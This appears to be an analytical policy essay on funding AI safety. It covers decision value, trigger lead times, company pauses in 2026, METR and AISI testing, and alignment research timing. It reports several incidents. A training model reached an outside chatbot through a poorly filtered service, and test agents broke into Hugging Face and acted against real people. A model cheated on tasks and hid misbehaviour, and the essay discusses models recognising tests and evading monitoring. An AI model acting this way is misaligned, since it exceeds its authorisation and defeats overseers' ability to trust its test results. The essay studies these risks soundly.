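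Weak premises do more damage if the ministry spends nothing while it waits. If the ministry were certain to learn the truth and act on it, waiting until halfway through the climb in capability would carry a risk of 7.6 percent, slightly below the 8.0 percent from committing at once. If it learns nothing or fails to act, it funds alignment research late, and the risk is 10 percent. With a 30 percent chance that the premises hold, the expected risk of waiting is about 9.3 percent. For waiting to match committing at once, all four premises would have to hold about 84 percent of the time, which means roughly 96 percent for each.

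A single probability of warning is also too simple, because hidden dangers give fewer warnings. Suppose the ministry has a 90 percent chance of a warning when tests can reveal the danger and a 20 percent chance when they cannot. Learning is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.1, or about 0.9 points, even if the ministry always acts on a warning. More than half of the original 1.9 points came from the hidden danger, where warnings are less likely.

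False alarms can also do harm. If research would have succeeded, a ministry that switches to compute governance by mistake raises the risk from 3 to 9 percent. If the chance of a false alarm in that case is 10 percent, and the chance of acting is still 50 percent, the gain falls from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.3. If the chance of a false alarm is above about 24 percent, the ministry would do better to ignore all warnings.

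### Preparing without a date

How much warning people get depends partly on how fast AI develops, and forecasts of that have changed quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put it at 2060. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, while some laboratory leaders expect it within one to four years. A chip-monitoring scheme that took three years to build would be ready before most of these dates but could be too late for the earliest.

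Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of futures instead of settling on a date. They think this requires flexibility to pursue different objectives as circumstances change, adaptiveness to respond to unexpected developments, and robustness to shocks. Robustness in this sense is narrower than doing acceptably across many possible futures without revision. They consider flexibility and adaptiveness especially important when time may be short, because fixed investments will fall behind if AI develops faster than expected.

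They also separate investments that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on a particular one. Whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments can use technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination, and AI laboratories can use safety research and evaluation capacity. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs only if it is not. By this logic, trained chip inspectors would be useful on any timeline, whereas a tight cap on training runs would make sense only if powerful AI arrives early.

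A common argument for early preparation is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid early for experts and tests they can still use.

Against this, Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. Taken far enough, the argument from unequal costs would justify almost any precaution. Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem when human extinction is at stake.

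Sarma and colleagues resolve the dispute by favouring actions that help in many scenarios. This is convincing for testing institutes and technical staff, whose main cost is money. It is less useful for deciding on strict limits, which could be vital on a short timeline and harmful on a long one. RAND evaluates AI systems itself, so it has some interest in recommending more money for evaluation. Language models wrote most of the study's first draft under the direction of human researchers. The advice on investments depends entirely on its reasoning, which readers can check.

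### Triggers and lead times

A trigger, whether for a review or for an action, helps only if

warning time ≥ time to recognise + time to decide + lead time.

Warning time here means the time between the first observable sign and the harm. A funder can gain time by looking for earlier signs, preparing safeguards, and agreeing in advance who will decide.

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if AI systems either complete software projects that take several weeks, without human help, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, although "leading" work may not mean the same thing as "substantially automating" it.

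They are much more doubtful about trip wires that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed government policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their importance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They therefore recommend tracking such indicators to guide regular reviews.

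A few months later, a threshold did slow a company down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for each. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

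OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met this threshold. The extra safeguards had started more than three weeks earlier, because they were triggered once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met it. Such a trigger causes more false alarms than one that requires proof, but in this case the alarm was correct.

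The threshold delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had strengthened its protections and limited access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, but it had also written the threshold, run the tests and judged its own safeguards good enough. This only partly resolves the doubts about trip wires, which concerned government policy. OpenAI could respond within weeks because it already had the engineers, the computing power and control over the model.

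Other safeguards take longer. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027. The company had only moderate confidence at the start because progress on a research problem is hard to predict, but it finished on 6 October 2026, about seven and a half months after setting the goal. If a developer had waited for a trigger before starting such a project and then released its model as quickly as OpenAI released Astra, the safeguard would have been more than six months late.

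Response time also matters in individual incidents. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a poorly filtered network service to consult an outside chatbot, which was not part of its authorised task. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen and staff were confused about what to do.

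A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a stricter rule for the most serious alerts. Teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, the response was several times too slow. A delay of this length may not matter much when a model is consulting a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal if a model were copying itself to outside computers.

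Triggers also go out of date. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure behind a threshold as well as change its value. For instance, a rule that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would miss a dangerous model trained with less. They also warn that early decisions about technology and rules can limit later ones, which is a reason to establish the power to revise a threshold when the threshold is set.

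### Who responded in 2026

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, states the fourth premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about whether developers were willing to do this, but much less about whether they would be required to.

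In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This shows that a company can withdraw a promise about its future behaviour before the promise is needed. A funder who had counted on that pledge as the response to a warning would have had to plan again. Anthropic could still choose to pause, so the change does not prove that it would ignore a serious warning.

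OpenAI's first pause followed an actual breach. In July, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research systems. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

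Some pauses are therefore possible despite commercial pressure. But the warning was a break-in that people could investigate and repair, and the pause was short. People would have no such opportunity if the first sign of danger were an irreversible loss of control, and a company might respond differently if safety required it to stop for years. The White House did not order the slowdown of Astra. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans.

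OpenAI also announced during the August pause that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that models were by then approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The revision made sense because most of the document dated from 2023 and focused on risks other than those of internal testing. The company described the changes as stronger safeguards. Even so, a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can change it just as it starts to apply.

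The September incident led OpenAI to pause training for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October after having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press reports in late September also said OpenAI had shelved the release of a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Withholding a model means giving up expected sales, so it is stronger evidence of willingness than a promise would be. However, withholding the model does not make it safe inside the company, where the break-in and the September incident both began.

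Since October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without access to the live internet. It plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not explain what those safeguards would be. The restriction stays in place if nobody acts, which is an advantage, but outsiders have no agreed standard for objecting if OpenAI lifts it too early.

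These pauses probably make companies seem to respond to warnings more often than they do. A company that pauses usually announces it, but a warning that staff overlook or dismiss may never become public. Exame also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have reacted earlier to containment failures. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

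Anthropic's delay in November is different because, by its own account, no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

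Anthropic's delay of its latest model lasts six weeks, and Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are only a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is "not satisfied" with progress by January, which leaves the decision to the company's own judgment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not always punish caution. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay, and Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks.

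Public authority remains weaker. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no official the power to make signatories keep their commitments. Anthropic signed it, and Amodei has since proposed that regulators be able to block a model's release, and also its training or use inside a company, if the risks are unacceptable. Such a law would greatly strengthen the fourth premise, but so far it is only a proposal.

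Since August 2026, the European Union has had the legal power to restrict a model's access to its market. A developer that wants European customers has to take this seriously, whatever it has promised. But officials may not recognise a danger in time or be willing to use the power. It also gives them less influence over models that are not yet for sale, such as the one in OpenAI's September incident, which was still in training.

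A British minister with £100 million cannot assume that any of these actors will respond when a test finds something alarming, and the AI Security Institute has no power to stop a release. If the minister thinks there is only an even chance of an effective response, they might do more good by spending part of the money on improving that chance, for example by having a law drafted or reaching an agreement with other governments on who acts first.

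### When to commit and when to wait

Rapid progress favours committing money now to safeguards that take longer to build than the warning is likely to last. The ministry can hold back money for grants more safely than money for chip monitoring, which takes longer to set up. On a very short timeline, however, a slow project would finish too late even if it started immediately. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of what they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and advise starting immediately with whatever can be ready quickly. A funder who is unsure of the timeline has reason to fund some slow projects and some quick ones.

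Hidden danger is another reason to commit money early, because it may never set off a trigger for later spending. In the ministry's example, compute governance protects best against hidden danger. Limiting internet access during training helps in a similar way, because it can contain a model even if nobody understands its intentions.

If authority is weak, the ministry should avoid plans that depend on somebody stepping in. One remedy is to make caution the default. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, a developer stays below a cap until the regulator raises it, so indecision slows development instead of letting it continue, as it would under a system of warnings. The cap still requires a regulator that can enforce it and a way to verify that developers comply. Without those, it is safer to spend early on safeguards that need no later permission.

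Waiting makes more sense when progress is slow, the harm first appears in small, repairable ways, and somebody with the power to act is watching. Job losses from AI may fit this description. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base retraining and unemployment support on the effects they observe, if disruption unfolds over years. Even then, governments would have to build the systems beforehand, because the necessary laws and administration take years to put in place. Where signals are clear, the ministry can treat AI safety money similarly. It can pay early for the staff, legal powers and tests that make a later response possible, and postpone the larger spending until it knows which response it needs.

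## What evaluation capacity is worth

Testing an AI system makes it safer only if someone makes a better decision because of the result. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to put a price on this in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company submitting a sealed bid for a contract. The most the company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid first is its expected profit with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it.

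The ministry wants low risk, not high profit, so in its case the formula is

value of information = min Σ *p*(*s*) × *r*(*a*, *s*) − Σ *q*(*m*) × min Σ *p*(*s* | *m*) × *r*(*a*, *s*).

As before, *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *r*(*a*, *s*) is the risk of option *a* in that state. "Min" means the ministry picks the option with the lowest expected risk. The first part of the formula is the lowest expected risk it can achieve with what it knows today. In the second part, *q*(*m*) is the probability that a test gives result *m*, and *p*(*s* | *m*) is the probability of state *s* after that result. The ministry chooses again for each possible result, and the formula averages the expected risks of those choices across the results.

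Free information never has negative value to someone who understands it, because they can ignore it. Its value is at most that of perfect knowledge, which lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points in the ministry's example.

### Tests that change a decision

A test has no decision value if its result could not change a decision. Suppose advisers put the probability that alignment research succeeds at 80 percent, and a study would move that estimate to either 78 or 82 percent, with the remaining probability divided equally between the other two states. Alignment research would still be the best choice in both cases, so the ministry should not pay for the study, however good the science. The same study could be worth something if the advisers' estimate were close to 76 percent, where the best choice switches to the even split.

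Now suppose the ministry can run a test before it commits its £100 million. The test raises an alarm if research is too slow and the danger is visible, but not in the other two states. The alarm has a 10 percent chance of coming, and the ministry would then fund evaluation, at a risk of 12 percent. Without an alarm it would fund alignment research, at a risk of 3 percent if research succeeds and 36 percent if the danger is hidden. The expected risk is

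0.1 × 12 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2 percent.

The test therefore lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, from 8.0 to 7.2 percent, while full knowledge would lower it by 1.9 points. The 1.1-point difference is due to the hidden danger, which the test cannot distinguish from success.

Advisers who give research a 50 percent chance of success gain only 0.25 percentage points from the same test. Their best plan without it is the even split, which has a 13 percent risk when the danger is visible, and switching to evaluation then lowers that risk by only one point. A ministry that has already spread its money has less to gain from information because its plan is never far from the best one.

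Waiting for the test could add more risk than the test removes. In the earlier example, having no safeguard until halfway through the climb in capability raised the risk by a quarter. The same increase here would raise the risk from 7.2 percent to 9.0 percent, which is worse than the 8.0 percent from committing at once. The ministry should therefore start funding safeguards while the tests run.

Better tests can be worth more than the original test. If new methods revealed the danger in half of the cases where it is now hidden, the probabilities would become 80, 15 and 5 percent, and the expected risk with the test would fall from 7.2 to 6.0 percent. Like the figures in the table, this 1.2-point gain depends on people being able to reduce a danger once they have found it.

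### Deterrence, public knowledge and trained staff

Testing can also do good without changing the funder's decision. A developer that expects an outside test may fix a fault beforehand, just as some people fill in their tax returns more carefully when they think they might be audited. The test might then find nothing and still have been worth its cost. This only works if a bad result would hurt the developer, for instance through lost sales or a regulator refusing approval.

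A predictable test may encourage developers to train their models to pass it. Sarma and colleagues list this pressure among the reasons benchmarks lose their value, along with test questions ending up in training data. They suggest benchmarks with new questions every month, tests generated by a program on the spot, and secret test sets under strict access controls. They also want this work done outside the leading laboratories.

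Published evaluation results also help people the ministry doesn't fund. A hospital can use them to decide whether to replace an old computer system, and another government can use them to decide which models to examine first. This benefit is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many of them would have done the same without the results.

Trained staff can also investigate an incident or judge whether a company's safety claims are credible. AI cannot yet replace them in designing tests. When METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

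### How much a pass proves

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of these pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. The chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is therefore

20 / (20 + 810) = 2.4 percent.

If the test catches only 30 percent of dangerous models, 70 of the 100 pass, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 70 / (70 + 810) = 8.0 percent. The announcement that a model has passed would look the same with either test, although passing the better test lowers the chance of danger by about three quarters and passing the weaker one lowers it by only a fifth. An alarm raises the chance to 47 percent with the better test and to 25 percent with the weaker one, so even the weaker test's alarms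 deserve attention.

A regulator might allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 5 percent. The weaker test would then have no decision value, because the regulator should hold the model back whatever the result. To bring the chance below 5 percent, the test would have to catch more than about 57 percent of dangerous models. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a similar rule, that an organisation should act only if its evidence justifies more confidence in the decision than a threshold it set beforehand. The threshold should be higher when a mistake would be worse.

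Two imaginary hospitals show why good evidence matters. Both use the same diagnostic system and report 94 percent accuracy. One introduced the system in a randomised trial and recorded when doctors overruled it. The other let doctors use it as they liked and kept no such records. Only the first can defend a confident decision to keep the system. A funder that pays for tests should therefore also pay for records and comparisons that let others check the results.

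A 5 percent limit makes sense if releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one. The next table shows the average loss per model, where holding back a safe model is a loss of 1 unit. When there is a test, the developer releases models that pass and holds back models that set off an alarm.

| What would happen without a test | No test | Test catches 30 percent | Test catches 80 percent |
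|---|---|---|---|
| Developer holds the model back | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| Developer releases the model | 1.90 | 1.42 | 0.47 |

The weaker test reduces the loss by 0.48 units if the developer would otherwise have released the model, because it stops some dangerous releases. If the developer would otherwise have held the model back, it increases the loss by 0.52 units, because people treat a pass as permission to release the model. The information has negative value in that case only because people trust the test more than they should.

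The required standard is much higher when harm is irreversible. If releasing a dangerous model were 999 times as bad as holding back a safe one, release would be justified only if the probability that the model was dangerous were below 0.1 percent. Passing a test would be enough only if the test caught more than 99 percent of dangerous models. Evaluators would need many known examples of dangerous models to show that a test was that good.

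Several weak tests can replace a strong one if their errors have different causes. If a model passes six independent tests that each catch 30 percent of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous is again 2.4 percent. However, nearly half of all safe models would fail at least one of the six. If all six tests miss the same dangerous models, the last five add nothing.

### The ceiling of METR's tests

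METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises what a model can do by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks the model should complete half the time. METR gives each model six attempts at every task, then fits a curve that relates success to task length. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

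In late January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few hard ones and on how analysts fit the curve. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, but those of earlier models by less.

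Cheating caused a much larger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

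| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know how much useful work the model can do, but a government that fears a model might ignore its instructions has reason to treat a successful exploit as a sign of ability. If a funder's trigger for a review were a horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, only the third estimate would set it off.

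METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion could be right, but it was less independent than one based on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

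*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new round of METR's evaluations. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models were weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

Tests can overstate ability as well as understate it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. METR partly agrees, describing its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. Horizons also vary greatly by subject. METR (2026) notes in its January list of limitations that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks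 that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A funder should therefore avoid basing a large decision on a single number.

More money would help with some of these problems. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model, and it skips some models because its capacity is limited. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. More staff could cover more models and write harder tasks, but they would still have to decide how to count cheating.

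### What access to a company adds

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn shows how much evaluators can learn inside a company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research. Some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

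The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the report led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. With results from public models alone, it would have been easier to argue that the pace had hardly changed. The assessment could help the ministry decide when to start chip monitoring, because a faster pace strengthens the case for starting early. However, the assessment depended on an invitation from Anthropic.

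### A cyber test that fell at once

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent part of 2026 building harder tests of hacking ability. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new simulated company network, Zero Energy, that has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in.

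Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had planned to use the test for several months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the test to last much longer.

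AISI can still use a test that models always solve to measure how quickly and cheaply they succeed. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, AISI needs a harder network to find out what newer models cannot do.

The result does not prove that these models could break into any well-defended organisation. AISI had switched off the models' misuse safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

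The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) by advising organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days. It also warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that none of the advice was new. The test therefore has decision value for organisations that had been putting these measures off, but little for those that had already taken them.

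Tests of the leading models can also give early warning about models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so if that gap holds, a downloadable model could match it at hacking between January and April 2027. AISI published its results on 1 December, so defenders would have one to four months to prepare. Testing GPT-6 Astra three months earlier would have given them much longer.

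### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model with dangerous tendencies could use it to behave well until the test is over. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often this happened. This shows that the problem exists in a leading model, but not how often it leads evaluators to pass a dangerous one.

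A good test could lose most of its value if dangerous models recognise it and behave deceptively. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the dangerous models that do not recognise it and none of those that do. If five out of eight dangerous models recognise the test, its overall catch rate falls to 30 percent, and a model that passes has an 8.0 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 2.4 percent. However, a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

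METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring found cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, because it thinks the monitoring would probably also detect more serious tendencies. This seems reasonable for a model that hides its faults badly, but less reassuring for one that hides them well. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

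*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a pass may be evidence of deception. This is true only if dangerous models are more likely to pass than safe ones. Suppose safe models pass 90 percent of the time, failing the rest through honest mistakes, while deceptive models pass 99 percent of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 11 percent. If dangerous models fail more often than safe ones, a pass is evidence of safety, though perhaps weak evidence.

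Evaluators can also look for deception by having an AI system review a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such a review of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The check works only if evaluators can see the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI avoids training its models on how their reasoning looks, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. METR adds that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade the monitoring. Finding that out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

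### Accidents and other costs

Some tests are dangerous to run. Evaluators may give a model hacking tools and internet access to find out what a capable attacker could do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took "sustained action against real people" beyond their task, and that other organisations had similar incidents.

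AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them before resuming most of its evaluation work around the start of October. A budget for evaluation therefore has to cover security as well as tests. An accident can also interrupt testing when ministers need the results, as happened at AISI while models were improving quickly.

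Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access poses less danger to outsiders, but the evaluator learns less about what it would do with access. Evaluators can simulate more of the outside world, although this costs money and may make the test easier for a model to recognise.

False alarms can also do harm. In the example with 1,000 models, either test holds back 90 safe ones, some of which might have helped doctors or cyber defenders. Evaluators can limit this harm by investigating alarms quickly, which again takes staff and access.

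### Whether testing is useful in every scenario

Sarma and colleagues argue for funding evaluation on any timeline, but their argument leaves open whether tests will reveal the danger. If tests don't reveal it, evaluation carries a 40 percent risk, the highest of the ministry's options. Spending the whole £100 million on testing could therefore be a poor choice even if testing is of some use in every scenario.

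Navaie objects more broadly that safety claims need evidence that something will not happen. A capable AI system can receive an unlimited variety of inputs, so no finite set of tests covers them all. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a figure that aircraft designers use for catastrophic failures per flight hour, they would need about three billion trials without a failure. Both calculations hold only if the trials resemble real use and the model does not recognise them as tests.

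Navaie also examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found no independent verification of the main claim in any of them. One person assessed this small sample, so it gives only a rough idea of how rare such checks are. The finding still supports paying outsiders to repeat important tests, which can uncover mistakes that the original team would miss.

The objection about false assurance is strongest when a pass persuades someone to release a model they would otherwise have held back. It is much weaker when the developer would have released the model anyway, as companies often do unless something stops them. A government can reduce the risk by treating a failed evaluation as a reason to stop a release, but not treating a pass as sufficient permission. It could also ask evaluators to publish estimates of the share of faults their tests catch. They could do this by building models with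 known faults and counting how many the tests find, although artificial faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Tests become outdated quickly, and the main effect is to raise their cost. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, while METR's enlarged collection reached its limit in about fourteen weeks. A £3 million set of tests costs £1.5 million a year if it lasts two years, but £12 million a year if evaluators have to replace it every three months. A one-off grant for a test suite is therefore a poor way to build evaluation capacity. The ministry would do better to pay for permanent staff, secure facilities and regular replacement of tests, and to reserve part of the money for finding dangers that today's tests miss.

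## What alignment research is worth

An evaluation can reveal that an AI system deceives its users, and alignment research is supposed to show how to train the deception out. In the ministry's example, spending the whole £100 million on alignment research leaves a 3 percent risk of catastrophe if the research succeeds, and an average risk of 28 percent across the two states in which it is too slow. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point therefore lowers the expected risk by 0.25 percentage points.

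The example takes the chance of success as given, but the value of a grant depends on how much it changes that chance. If companies will solve the problem anyway, or if nobody can solve it, the grants achieve nothing. A programme that raises the chance from 10 to 14 percent reduces the risk as much as one that raises it from 80 to 84 percent, so a pessimist can value the next grant as highly as an optimist does.

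Extra money usually buys less and less, because funders pick the best researchers and the most promising ideas first. Some of the work has to happen in sequence, so a larger budget does little to speed it up. The results also have to apply to systems stronger than any that researchers can study today.

### Working early or late

In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Somebody who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find out that the dangerous systems work differently, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades too early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

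Training, recruitment and changes of direction are worth more when they come early. An hour of recruiting, for example, might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Ord therefore recommended spending more of the next decade on activities like these, and turning to research on specific risks afterwards.

That decade has passed, and some laboratory leaders now expect AGI within four years, whereas the survey Ord relied on put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Researchers can also test their ideas on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so they can judge better than in 2014 which work will be useful. By Ord's reasoning, direct research now deserves a larger share of the money. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also concludes that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive should shape the whole portfolio of work. Some training and recruitment therefore still makes sense, in case AGI is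 decades away.

Ord also pointed out that some research is like building a skyscraper, where each storey must wait for the one below. Suppose an alignment method needs four consecutive steps of nine months each. It will take three years however much the ministry spends. If dangerous systems arrive in two years, doubling the grants will not get the method finished in time, though starting a year earlier would have. Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. However, on the shortest forecasts, dangerous systems may be only a couple of years away.

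### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Gan's model quantifies these considerations for an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research receives 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent at what Gan calls full speed. The model covers the 18 months in which AI systems go from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months.

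The danger at any moment is

(danger of the current level + danger of the next step) × e^(−*S*),

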